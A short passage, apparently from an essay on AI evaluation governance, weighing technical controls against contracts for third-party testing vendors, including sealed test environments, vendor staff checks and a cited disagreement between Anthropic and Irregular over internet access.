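Technical limits look better in the example because it leaves out their drawbacks. Building a secure workspace for thousands of experts may take months, and a vendor that sees too little data may do worse work. Halving the data also may not halve the harm.

Developers also have good reason to use contracts, because a testing firm must agree before a developer can install monitoring on its machines, forbid it to keep copies or make it use a particular workspace. Anthropic's new practices for testers are mostly technical, but Anthropic presents them to testers as commitments.

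Written terms can sometimes prevent a failure directly. Anthropic and Irregular had different understandings of whether the test environment would have internet access. A one-page specification listing the permitted connections and the person responsible for testing them might have revealed this before the first run.

Assessments and contracts also cover risks that software can't detect, such as a new freelancer using a false name or also working for a rival. The vendor has to check for these, so the developer needs a contract that specifies the checks and lets the developer verify a sample of them.

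Staff time may determine how much developers rely on vendor assessments and how much on technical checks. Many organizations spend more than 40 hours on one vendor assessment. If verifying that a test environment is sealed took five minutes, the same 40 hours would cover 480 checks. A developer could use both, under a contract that lets it withhold the key to an unreleased model until it has seen the result of that day's check.
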